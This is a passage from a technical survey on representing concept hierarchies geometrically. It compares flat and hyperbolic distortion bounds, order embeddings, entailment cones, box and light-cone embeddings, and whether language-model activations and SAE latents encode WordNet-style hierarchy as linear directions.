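| Space | Distortion in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Flat, 2 dimensions | On the order of √n, if all edges have length 1 |
| Flat, a fixed number d above 2 | At least on the order of n^(1/d), and at most n^(1/(d − 1)) |
| Flat, unlimited dimensions | On the order of √(log log n) |
| Hyperbolic, 2 dimensions | As close to 1 as desired, given enough precision |

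The first two rows come from *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003), which proved the result for the plane and reported the earlier bounds for higher dimensions. *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) showed that the rate in the third row also holds for a wider class of tree-like structures.

Distortion grows much more slowly when the number of dimensions is unlimited than when it is fixed. As n rises from a thousand to a trillion, √n rises from about 32 to a million, while √(log log n), with logarithms to base 2, rises only from 1.8 to 2.3. These numbers illustrate rates of growth and aren't the actual distortions, because the theorems leave out constant factors.

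Papers on hyperbolic methods often confuse these results. Hays (2026), in *Resonant Sparse Geometry Networks*, says that embedding a tree in flat space requires distortion of at least the order of log n. That bound is correct for arbitrary sets of distances, but not for trees. Linial, Magen and Saks showed in *Low distortion euclidean embeddings of trees* that trees need distortion of at most the order of log log n, and Matoušek later improved this result. In a fixed number of dimensions, however, log n is too low for large trees.

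### Squared distances that match the tree

Flat space can represent every distance in a tree exactly if we use squared distance. Give each edge its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Put the root at the origin, and place every other node at the sum of the edge vectors on the path from the root. For the tree in which animal has the children bird and mammal, this gives:

- animal = 0
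- bird = e₁
- mammal = e₂
- owl = e₁ + e₃
- dog = e₂ + e₄

The difference between owl and dog is e₁ + e₃ − e₂ − e₄. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is the number of steps from owl to dog. Similarly, owl minus bird is e₃, so the squared distance is 1. Owl minus mammal is e₁ + e₃ − e₂, so the squared distance is 3.

The same calculation works for any two nodes in any tree. The edges shared by their paths from the root cancel out, leaving one vector for each edge between them. These vectors are at right angles, so the squared length of their sum equals the number of edges between the nodes. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016) uses the same construction for evolutionary trees whose edges have different lengths, giving an edge of length w a vector of length √w.

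This doesn't contradict Bourgain's theorem, which is about ordinary distance. The ordinary distance from owl to dog is √4 = 2, only twice the distance from owl to bird, although the path is four times as long. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) proves that no power smaller than 2 would work for every tree. A star with many leaves again shows why. If every leaf is one unit from the centre, some two leaves must be at most slightly more than √2 apart. The path between them has length 2, so √2 has to be squared to match it.

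Squaring doesn't change which of two distances is larger, so the nearest nodes in this encoding are always the nearest nodes in the tree. The encoding can also rank ancestors above all other nodes, as the WordNet test requires. De Sa and colleagues do this in hyperbolic space by doubling edge lengths at each level, and the same lengths work in flat space. If the edges below animal have length 1 and those below bird and mammal have length 2, the squared distances from owl are 2 to bird, 3 to animal, 4 to mammal and 6 to dog, so both ancestors rank first. With enough dimensions, flat space could therefore reach a perfect MAP on any tree.

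Another option is city-block distance, which adds the differences between coordinates without squaring them. Owl and dog differ by 1 in each of four coordinates, so this distance is also exactly 4. *Dimension reduction for finite trees in L_1* (Lee, de Mesmay and Moharrami, 2011) proves that city-block distance can reproduce the distances in any tree almost perfectly with a number of dimensions proportional to log n. The distortion argument therefore applies to straight-line distance, but not to every way of measuring distance between lists of coordinates.

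Ideally, a linear dictionary represents an owl with this same encoding. In the absorption example, the activation for an owl token was p + c, the bird vector plus the part specific to owls. If every latent adds what distinguishes its concept from the parent, the reconstruction is a sum of edge vectors, so a linear decoder can represent a tree this way without any change to its equation.

### How many dimensions this takes

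The exact encoding needs one dimension for every node except the root. If WordNet's 82,115 nouns formed a tree, encoding them would take 82,114 dimensions, far more than an activation has. But most of these dimensions are unnecessary if the edge vectors only have to be nearly at right angles.

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues therefore suggest giving each edge a random vector with an average squared length of 1. If two nodes are m steps apart, their squared distance is m on average. The paper's formula for the spread contains a slip, but the correct standard deviation is easy to derive. Each of the d coordinates of the difference is normally distributed with variance m/d, so the sum of their squares has a standard deviation of m√(2/d). For owl and dog, this gives:

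| Dimensions | Typical relative error | Squared distance from owl to dog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 4 ± 1.8 |
| 512 | 6.3% | 4 ± 0.25 |
| 4,096 | 2.2% | 4 ± 0.09 |

With 82,115 nodes there are about 3.4 billion pairs, and the distances between some of them will be much less accurate than usual. In 4,096 dimensions, the worst error would probably be no more than about 15%, which is small enough to tell 2 steps from 3, but not always 4 from 5.

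The savings increase with the size of the tree. *Embedding Finite Metric Spaces into Normed Spaces*, a textbook chapter, proves the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that any n points in flat space also fit in a flat space with on the order of (log n)/ε² dimensions, with all distances accurate to within a factor of 1 + ε. Squaring the number of nodes therefore only doubles the dimensions needed. An approximate encoding of a complete binary tree with D levels needs only on the order of D dimensions. Hays says that such a tree needs on the order of 2^D flat dimensions, which is about right for the exact encoding.

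The lemma also shows when the bound for unlimited dimensions becomes relevant. With n concepts, a flat space needs only a number of dimensions proportional to log n, rather than one per concept, to do almost as well as a space with unlimited dimensions. The constant factor is large if the distances have to be very accurate.

At least one language model, BERT (2018), seems to use squared distances for a kind of tree. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes how Hewitt and Manning found a linear transformation of BERT's word vectors after which the squared distance between two words approximately matched the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Coenen and colleagues found that the match was loose, with the average squared length of a single step ranging from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*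 (2021) reports that a hyperbolic version of their method recovered these trees better. Grammatical trees connect the words in one sentence, so these results don't show how BERT arranges concepts such as owl and bird.

### What the argument shows for language models

The distortion argument is a weak case against flat dictionaries for language models. It is strongest in two to about 20 dimensions, and even a small model such as Pythia-70M has 512. With that many dimensions, a flat space can represent a large tree so that squared distances roughly match path lengths. Bansal and Benton's results show that ordinary training can also find a good flat arrangement of WordNet, at least for ranking.

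A supporter of hyperbolic space could reply that a concept tree has to share a model's dimensions with grammar, spelling, position and other information. The vectors for all of these interfere slightly with one another. This concern is reasonable, but it applies to flat lists of concepts as well as to trees. It would support hyperbolic space only if models used curved space to save room, which has to be tested on their activations rather than proved mathematically.

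The argument does matter in practice when comparing a dictionary with WordNet. If the dictionary follows the sum-of-edges encoding, ordinary distances will make long paths look too short. An evaluator who compares those distances directly with path lengths could conclude that the dictionary has missed the hierarchy, even though squaring the distances would recover it.

Hyperbolic space has a clearer advantage when a concept map has to be small. De Sa and colleagues' 10 dimensions at 32 bits each take up 320 bits per noun, while 50 flat dimensions at the same precision take up 1,600. All of WordNet's nouns would therefore take up about 3 megabytes instead of 16. The saving could be useful for a search index with billions of entries, but it makes little difference to an interpretability dictionary, because the decoder vectors for 82,115 latents in a 4,096-dimensional model already take up about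 1.3 gigabytes.

The advantage is greatest on a screen, which has only two dimensions and where flat distortion can grow with the square root of the number of concepts. A researcher could keep a flat SAE and display its latents in a hyperbolic disc, with general concepts in the middle and specific ones around them. The display would have to let the user change which concept is in the middle, because on a disc 1,000 pixels wide, everything more than about 7 hyperbolic units from the centre is within one pixel of the edge. To see the different kinds of owl, for example, a user would first have to move "owl" to the middle.

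## The case for order embeddings, cones and boxes

Distance can't show that an owl is a kind of bird and not the other way round, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions, whether the space is flat or hyperbolic. Nickel and Kiela needed a separate rule, based on how far each noun lay from the centre, to score which of two nouns was a kind of the other. Other geometries build in the direction by representing "is a kind of" as an inequality or as one region inside another, and most of them work in flat space.

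### Order as an inequality

Mathematicians call the relation "is a kind of" a partial order. It is transitive, so if an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, then an owl is an animal. Two different concepts can't each be a kind of the other, and for some pairs, such as owl and dog, neither is a kind of the other.

Lists of numbers have the same properties if we compare them coordinate by coordinate. Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, give each concept a list of non-negative coordinates and count x as a kind of y when

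xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every coordinate i

Larger coordinates therefore mean a more specific concept, and the most general concept is at the origin. Two coordinates are enough for the small animal tree:

- animal = (0, 0)
- bird = (1, 0)
- owl = (2, 0)
- mammal = (0, 1)
- dog = (0, 2)

Owl counts as a bird because 2 ≥ 1 and 0 ≥ 0. It doesn't count as a mammal, because its second coordinate is smaller than mammal's. The penalty for breaking the order is

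E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²

The penalty is 0 for "an owl is a bird" and 1 for "a bird is an owl". Training pushes it towards 0 for true pairs and above a set margin for false ones. Without false pairs, every concept could end up at the same point with no penalty.

Vendrov and colleagues trained 50-dimensional embeddings on WordNet and held out 4,000 of its roughly 838,000 concept pairs. The task was to distinguish these from false pairs, made by replacing one concept with a random one. Order embeddings were right 90.6% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the same model with a symmetric distance. However, chaining the known pairs, with no learning, scored 88.2%.

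### Cones that narrow with depth

In an order embedding, any two concepts have room for a shared child. The point (1, 1), for example, is below both bird and mammal. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, replaced these regions with narrower ones that overlap less. Each concept is a point in the Poincaré ball, with a cone that opens away from the centre and must contain all its more specific concepts. The angle between the cone's axis and its side, which is half the aperture, is

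ψ(x) = arcsin(K(1 − ‖x‖²)/‖x‖)

where K is a constant. With K = 0.1, the angle is 28.7° at a radius of 0.2, 8.6° at 0.5 and 1.2° at 0.9. To check whether owl is in bird's cone, measure the angle at bird between the outward direction and the shortest path to owl. Owl is inside if this angle is no larger than ψ, and otherwise the penalty is the excess.

The formula makes the cones nest. If owl is in bird's cone, owl's whole cone is too, so everything below owl is also below bird. No such cone can exist at the centre, so training keeps concepts out of a small ball around it.

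Cones also work in flat space, where the angle is arcsin(K/‖x‖). Ganea and colleagues compared the two versions on WordNet's nouns. The training data always included the direct links, plus a varying share of the indirect ones, such as owl to animal. The test mixed held-out indirect links with ten times as many false ones. With 10 dimensions, the F1 scores were:

| Share of indirect links in training | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
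|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order embeddings | 43.0% | 69.7% | 79.4% | 84.1% |
| Flat cones | 31.3% | 81.5% | 84.5% | 81.6% |
| Hyperbolic cones | 32.2% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 94.4% |

The hyperbolic cones in this comparison started from finished Poincaré embeddings, while the flat cones started from flat embeddings. When Ganea and colleagues started both from the Poincaré embeddings, the flat cones did about as well as the hyperbolic ones. The researchers acknowledge that treating hyperbolic points as flat ones has no mathematical justification, but the result suggests that the hyperbolic cones' advantage came mostly from the starting arrangement rather than from their curvature. Hyperbolic training produced that arrangement, though, which a supporter of hyperbolic space could fairly count in its favor. The experiment also used only 5 and 10 dimensions, where hyperbolic embeddings have their largest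 advantage.

### Boxes and probabilities

Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, represent each concept as a box inside a cube with sides of length 1. A box has a minimum and a maximum in every dimension, and its volume is the concept's probability. The probability of a given b is the share of b's box that a's box covers:

P(a | b) = Vol(a ∩ b) / Vol(b)

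Here is an example in two dimensions, where volume is just area:

| Concept | Box | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | [0.1, 0.5] × [0.2, 0.7] | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Owl | [0.2, 0.3] × [0.3, 0.5] | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Fish | [0.6, 0.9] × [0.1, 0.6] | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |

The owl box is entirely inside the bird box, so their overlap is the owl box's full area, 0.02. P(bird | owl) is therefore 0.02/0.02 = 1, meaning every owl is a bird, and P(owl | bird) is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, meaning a tenth of birds are owls. The bird box ends at 0.5 on the first axis and the fish box starts at 0.6, so they don't overlap and P(bird | fish) is 0.

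Order embeddings can't express this kind of exclusion. An earlier extension gave them probabilities by measuring the region below each point. Vilnis and colleagues proved that under a broad class of measures, each region is equivalent to a box with one corner fixed at the top corner of the cube. Any two such boxes overlap by at least the product of their volumes. If bird and fish kept the same probabilities, they would overlap by at least 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, so at least a fifth of fish would be birds.

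Vilnis and colleagues also trained two-dimensional boxes on 19 invented concepts, using only the probabilities of single concepts and pairs. The probability of "grizzly bear" was 0.12 overall, 0.30 given "brown", 0.38 given "brown" and "omnivore", and 0 given "white". On the WordNet test that Vendrov and colleagues had used, boxes scored 92.2% and probabilistic order embeddings with the same number of parameters scored 91.7%, so being able to express exclusion barely improved accuracy there.

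### Boxes that don't touch

Exclusion makes boxes harder to train. Suppose the owl box starts in the wrong place, at [0.6, 0.7] × [0.3, 0.5], just to the right of the bird box. On the first axis, the length of their overlap is

max(0, 0.5 − 0.6) = 0

If the owl box moves slightly in any direction, the overlap is still zero, so the gradient is zero and gives no signal about where to move the box. Vilnis and colleagues worked around this by shrinking the smallest box that encloses both boxes, which pulls them together until they touch.

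Later methods instead soften the edges by replacing max(0, z) with the softplus function, t·log(1 + e^(z/t)), which is always positive. With t = 0.05, the overlap length in the example becomes about 0.006. It rises to about 0.016 if the owl box shifts 0.05 to the left, so training now moves the box in the right direction.

Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings* that nested boxes can get stuck too. Suppose 90% of pets in the data are mammals, but the pet box is entirely inside the mammal box. Small movements of either box leave the overlap unchanged, so the error persists. They treat the position of every edge as random, following a Gumbel distribution, and train on the expected overlap, so every edge of both boxes affects the result and receives a gradient.

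They also note that boxes can represent any tree in a single dimension. For example, animal could be the interval from 0 to 1, bird from 0 to 0.5, owl from 0.1 to 0.2, and mammal from 0.6 to 1. Representing a tree's order therefore takes fewer dimensions than representing its distances, which takes two in hyperbolic space. However, earlier box models were hard to train with so few dimensions.

### Light cones, and what each geometry can express

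A partial order allows a concept to have two parents, which a tree does not. Even a few such concepts can affect many others, because everything below them also has more than one route to the top. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2,213 of WordNet's 82,115 noun concepts have more than one parent, but about 26% have more than one route to the top.

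Anabalón and colleagues place concepts in the spacetime of special relativity, with two dimensions of space and one of time. This spacetime is flat, but time and space enter its measure of separation with opposite signs:

Δs² = −Δt² + (distance in space)²

A child must come later than its parent by more than the distance between them in space. It then lies in the parent's future light cone, the region that a signal from the parent could reach without travelling faster than light. With one dimension of space, the child must have larger values of both t + x and t − x, where t is time and x is position, so this is the two-coordinate order of Vendrov and colleagues turned by 45 degrees.

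The algorithm gives each concept a random position in space and moves children later in time until every child is in its parents' light cones. Unrelated concepts can end up in a child's past too, so Anabalón and colleagues identify the parent as the concept in the child's past with the smallest −Δs². This gave the correct chain of ancestors for about 90% of nouns, and the algorithm then moved the misplaced ones until all the chains were correct.

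The finished embedding reproduced one hierarchy for each of WordNet's nouns. A smaller embedding, using an extra threshold, also reproduced the mammal hierarchy, including a concept with two parents. These results show that three flat dimensions can store a large hierarchy. The researchers did not test whether light cones help predict missing links, since they used the correct answers to make the repairs and held out no links.

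The four geometries differ in what they can express:

| Geometry | Several parents | Exclusion | Partial overlap | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order embedding | Yes | No | Yes | Only with an added measure |
| Entailment cone | Yes | Yes, if the cones point in different directions | Yes | No |
| Box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Light cone | Yes, with an extra rule for finding them | No, because any two future light cones eventually meet | Yes | No |

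Boxes are the most expressive of the three, and researchers have used them to extend real taxonomies. *Insert or Attach* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of adding "cat" below both "domestic animal" and "vertebrate" and above "Siamese cat". Its method scores each possible position by how well the boxes nest and by how close their centres are. The method beat earlier ones on four datasets, although some of the improvement may come from parts of its design other than the boxes.

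### Order among latents

An SAE whose latents follow a concept tree already contains this kind of order. Suppose three latents fire like this:

| | Animal latent | Bird latent | Owl latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token about a bird of no particular kind | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token about an owl | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token about a dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The owl token's row has values at least as high as the bird token's row on every latent. This is the order embedding of Vendrov and colleagues, in which more specific things have larger coordinates. It is also the sum-of-edges encoding from the distortion argument, with each latent's value as one coordinate. The columns have the reverse order, since the bird latent fires at least as strongly as the owl latent on every token.

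To ask that a parent latent fire at least as strongly as its child is therefore to impose an order constraint. Its penalty has the same form as before:

‖max(0, f_owl − f_bird)‖²

where each f lists a latent's values over the tokens. The penalty is 0 for the latents in the table. If the owl latent absorbs the bird latent, so that they fire at √2 and 0 on the owl token, it rises to 2.

However, this constraint may be too strong. In the theory of Peng and colleagues, absorption stops being beneficial because a child is sometimes stronger than its parent. A weaker constraint requires only that the parent fire, at any strength, whenever the child does. The gate in Tree SAE enforces this, so one of the linear tree designs already includes an order.

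Such a gate is useful because an ordinary ReLU latent fires on a half-space, and one half-space fits inside another only if their boundaries are parallel. The owl latent's half-space therefore can't lie inside the bird latent's unless the two encoder vectors point the same way. The latents may still nest on the activations that occur in practice, but this isn't guaranteed. With a gate, the owl latent fires only where the two half-spaces overlap, which is always inside the bird latent's half-space.

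### A lattice from linear directions

Intersections of half-spaces are also the basis of the Lattice Representation Hypothesis, which Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposed in March. It combines linear directions with formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that builds concepts from a table of objects and their attributes. For example:

| | Has feathers | Hunts mice | Has fur |
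|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robin | Yes | No | No |
| Cat | No | Yes | Yes |

In this method, a concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, and it must include every object that has those attributes. "Has feathers" gives the concept containing owl and robin, and "hunts mice" gives the one containing owl and cat. Owl has both attributes, so the concept containing only owl is below both of these. Concepts ordered this way form a lattice, a partial order in which any two concepts have a meet, the most general concept below both, and a join, the most specific concept above both. Here, the concept containing only owl is the meet of the other two.

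Xiong gives each attribute m a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m in the model's activation space. An object with vector v has the attribute if

v · d_m ≥ τ_m

Each attribute is then a half-space, and a concept is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so more specific concepts lie inside more general ones. Xiong proves that such directions and thresholds always produce a lattice, but so does any table of yes-or-no answers, even a random one, so the proof doesn't show whether a model's lattice matches human concepts.

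To test that, Xiong used WordNet concepts for animals, plants, food, events and cognition, and used GPT-4o to choose attributes and label which concepts had them. For each attribute, Xiong found the direction that best separated the concepts with it from those without it. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these directions predicted the attributes with F1 scores from 69.7% to 83.2%, compared with 50.1% to 68.4% for a simpler baseline based on averages.

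Xiong then predicted which concepts were kinds of other concepts. For example, a concept counted as a kind of bird if it scored highly on the attributes most typical of birds. On Llama 3.1 8B, the lattice method's F1 scores ranged from 68.3% for events to 77.1% for animals, while the baseline's best score was 66.7%. The lattice method did worse on Mistral 7B, where it scored 57.1% on plants and the baseline scored 60.5%.

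Meets and joins also matched WordNet better than the baselines did, but some of the examples are odd. The top results for the meet of horse and zebra include horse, pony and stallion, none of which is a zebra. This may be partly because the scoring formula gives the meet the lower of the two concepts' values on each attribute, although something that was both a horse and a zebra would need the attributes of both. Together, the tests show that a researcher can recover a rough order from linear directions, but they don't show that the model uses this order.

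### Whether SAE latents preserve the order

Xiong chose directions using labelled attributes, but an SAE has to find its latents without labels. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* tests whether 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B preserve human hierarchies. Like the first-letter experiment, it uses spelling, but with nested sets of words, such as those starting with "st" within those starting with "s".

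They matched each set of words to the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. If the SAE preserved the order, the latent for "st" would fire on only some of the tokens that activate the latent for "s". This held for 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs. In 39% of pairs, both sets matched the same latent, and in 29% the smaller set's latent fired on some tokens that did not activate the larger set's latent.

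One reason is that the latents represent slightly different concepts from the human ones. A typical letter latent responds to something like "this letter is near the start", so words starting with "tw" activate both the "t" latent and the "w" latent. The "w" latent is more selective, so "tw" ends up under "w" instead of "t". Meaning-based hierarchies failed in a similar way. Days of the week had their own latents, but 60% of these were not inside the latent for time.

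The 0.8% figure depends heavily on how the researchers matched concepts to latents. Between 78% and 98% of child concepts fell within the parent's latent, so a detector for the parent would often work on them. The main failure is that the child's best latent is not a subset of the parent's best latent.

The SAE latents could also be ordered by the tokens they fired on. For each latent, the researchers looked for the most selective other latent that covered it, meaning one that fired on at least 70% of the tokens it fired on. When the covering latent fired on fewer than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs matched a specific concept with a more general one, such as CNN with news media. But for 87% of latents, the covering latent fired on at least 1% of all tokens.

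As L0 increased, the probability that a parent latent fired alongside its child rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. This supports the flat-dictionary view that absorption results from too tight a limit on active latents. Unlike most of the evidence for that view, this result comes from a language model's activations for single tokens. At the highest L0 values, however, latents also began to respond to unrelated concepts.

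Nested latents don't prove that the concepts are nested either. In a separate test on artificial clusters with no parents or children, the regions for inner clusters covered 92% to 95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70% to 73% of their inner neighbours. The SAE's geometry produced an apparent hierarchy that wasn't in the labels.

### Adding order without curving the space

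A dictionary can encode order without using curved space. Order embeddings and boxes work in flat space, entailment cones have a flat version, and thresholds on linear directions are enough to define a lattice. A researcher can therefore constrain when latents fire without changing the decoder's sum, as in the linear tree designs.

An image-and-text model of the tree of life gives some evidence that this can work in practice. Sastry, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Global and Local Entailment Learning for Natural World Imagery*, trained it with a loss that enforces order through angles in flat space. They measured whether labels from kingdom down to species lay progressively farther from the root, with a score of 1 meaning perfect order. Their model scored 0.963, while two hyperbolic methods that started from the same pretrained model scored 0.403 and 0.571. A version that started from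 a different model scored 0.993. The comparison favours their method because its loss trains directly for this order. An existing flat model without this training scored 0.825, so the hyperbolic methods' low scores don't show much about curvature in general.

For an SAE with known parents and children, the training loss could be

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ max(0, f_child(x) − f_parent(x))²

where λ sets the strength of the constraint and the sum runs over the parent–child pairs. This loss has a loophole. A latent that fires strongly on every token satisfies the inequality for any child, and takes up only one of the places that the sparsity limit allows. The Gemma SAEs already have many broad latents that could play this role. Order embeddings avoid a similar collapse by training on false pairs as well as true ones, and an SAE would need something equivalent. One option is Peng and colleagues' lift test,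 which rejects parents that fire on texts of all kinds.

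## Whether models store hierarchy as linear directions

If a dictionary is meant to explain a model, the choice to add order constraints, cones or curved space depends partly on how the model represents hierarchy. Several experiments support the linear account, in which an owl's vector is the bird vector plus another vector. But the clearest experiments used the word vectors at the end of the model, while SAEs usually decompose activations from the middle.

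### A concept as a vector with a length

A language model has a fixed vector g(y), called an unembedding, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that the next token is y is proportional to exp(ℓ·g(y)), where ℓ is the model's final activation. Adding a vector v to ℓ therefore changes the log odds of token y₁ over token y₀ by v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used this fact to work out what a vector for "animal" would have to look like. They require that adding it makes animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. The argument goes like this:

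1. Adding ℓ_animal must not change the odds of "owl" against "dog", so ℓ_animal·(g(owl) − g(dog)) = 0. Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with ℓ_animal.
2. All the other words must also share one dot product, and a suitable choice of origin makes it 0. The animal words then all lie equally far along the animal direction, and that distance becomes the length of ℓ_animal.
3. The step ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal has one dot product with all birds and another with all other animals. It represents the contrast between the two groups.
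4. Adding ℓ_animal must not affect this contrast, or it would favour some animals over others. The two vectors are therefore at right angles:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

The right angle depends on how we measure angles. If we stretch the unembeddings and shrink the activations to compensate, the model's probabilities stay the same but the angles change. Park and colleagues choose the stretching that makes the unembeddings vary equally in all directions, which statisticians call whitening:

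g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Here γ(y) is the original unembedding and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. Without whitening, the predicted right angles didn't appear in Gemma. This matters for SAEs because they normally work in the original coordinates.

By the same reasoning, the step from animal to bird is perpendicular to the step from bird to owl. A concept's vector is then a sum of perpendicular parts, much as in the sum-of-edges encoding, although the theorem doesn't require siblings' steps to be perpendicular to each other.

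Sibling categories form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If a model can give "bird", "mammal" and "fish" any combination of probabilities, their three vectors must form a triangle. If the vectors lay on one line, moving along it to raise one category's probability would also change the odds between the other two. Four such categories form a tetrahedron. The shape is at right angles to ℓ_animal, so moving between its corners changes the kind of animal but not whether the word is an animal.

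On this account, the full vectors for related concepts overlap heavily. If ℓ_animal has length 2, and the steps from it to bird and mammal have length 1 and are perpendicular to ℓ_animal and to each other, the cosine similarity is 0.89 between animal and bird and 0.80 between bird and mammal. Park and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods should instead look for ℓ_animal, ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. A linear dictionary without absorption would contain such vectors.

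### The WordNet tests and their controls

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the unembeddings of Gemma-2B, which have 2,048 dimensions, and found similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. They used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words, then measured how far the remaining words lay along it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words, the average scores were close to those values. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, held-out members of the category scored about 0.

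They also calculated what happens to the model's output when they add the vector for a broad contrast. The theory predicts a large change in the log odds for that contrast and none for a narrower contrast beneath it:

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change for the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
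| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the prediction well, but individual pairs of words fit less well. The figures after ± are standard deviations over these pairs. A typical mammal–reptile pair shifted by about 1.2, which multiplies or divides the odds by more than 3. The change also depends only on the unembeddings, not on any text the model is reading, so the experiment did not test how the model processes a sentence.

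Right angles are harder to test, because unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Two critical posts, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argued that the reported right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and added several in a second version. Park disputed one counterexample, in which "sadness" was supposedly perpendicular to the difference between "sadness" and "joy". With a properly estimated vector for "joy", the cosine was 0.68.

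One new baseline replaced each concept's parent with a random concept. The cosine between the random parent and the step to the child was far from 0, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the result. Another baseline shuffled the unembeddings, which made the categories meaningless, but the cosines stayed near 0.

The perpendicularity arises because a child concept's words are a subset of its parent's. Suppose a parent has N words with random, perpendicular vectors of squared length d, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The parent's squared length and its dot product with the child are then both d/N, so the difference between the parent and child vectors is perpendicular to the parent, whatever the words mean.

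Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept to break this link. The shuffled vectors then had cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near 0. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles reflect meaning and not just overlapping word lists.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it may reflect similarity within categories more than hierarchy. Real animal words resemble one another, so two different samples of them have nearly the same average, which isn't true of shuffled words. Averaging also explains part of the result. If the children divide up all of a parent's words, the average of the children's vectors, weighted by size, is the parent's vector. The weighted differences between the children's vectors and the parent's then cancel out, so they can't all point in the parent's direction or all in the opposite direction. This holds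 exactly for simple averages but only roughly for Park and colleagues' estimator, which also accounts for variation within a category. Averaging doesn't force the cosine to be near 0 for every child, so that part of the result depends on the data.

### How word counts produce the same pattern

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the geometry without any assumption about what concept vectors are for. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet also appear near each other more often in text. For words i and j, they measure this with

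M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words close together and P_i P_j is what it would be if they were independent. M ranges from −2 to 2 and is 0 for independent words. In English Wikipedia, its average fell roughly exponentially with d, the number of steps between two words in a simplified WordNet tree:

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

This gives about 1.97 for a word with itself, then 0.57, 0.17, 0.05 and 0.01 for words one to four steps apart.

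Word2vec, an older method, learns word vectors whose dot products approximately match the entries of M. The eigenvectors of M therefore show how the word vectors are arranged. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values over the words that M only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. The patterns with large eigenvalues account for most of the variation among the word vectors.

Take a tree in which animal has the children bird and mammal, bird has owl and robin, and mammal has dog and cat. Give owl the value 1, robin −1 and every other word 0. Multiplying by M gives owl a new value of f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 and robin −1.80. Every other word is equally far from owl and robin, so their contributions cancel and it stays at 0. The owl–robin contrast is therefore an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.80. The contrast between the bird and mammal branches has a larger eigenvalue, because the words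 within each branch reinforce one another. With the fitted f, the four leading eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvalue | Animal | Bird | Mammal | Owl | Robin | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

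The top pattern has the same sign everywhere. The next separates birds from mammals, and the last two separate the animals within each branch. Nava and Wyart proved that this coarse-to-fine order holds for every tree with a fixed number of children per node, as long as f is positive and always decreasing.

They tested the prediction on 11,735 words, using word2vec-style vectors computed from Wikipedia and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, both with 2,048 dimensions. They sampled trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 from each of 21 starting concepts, and compared the leading eigenvectors with the predicted ones. Both sets of vectors matched the theory much better than shuffled words did. They also matched it better than a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 words but moved them to different places in the tree. With trees of seven words, they could test 144 starting concepts, and most still matched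 the theory better than the stricter baseline.

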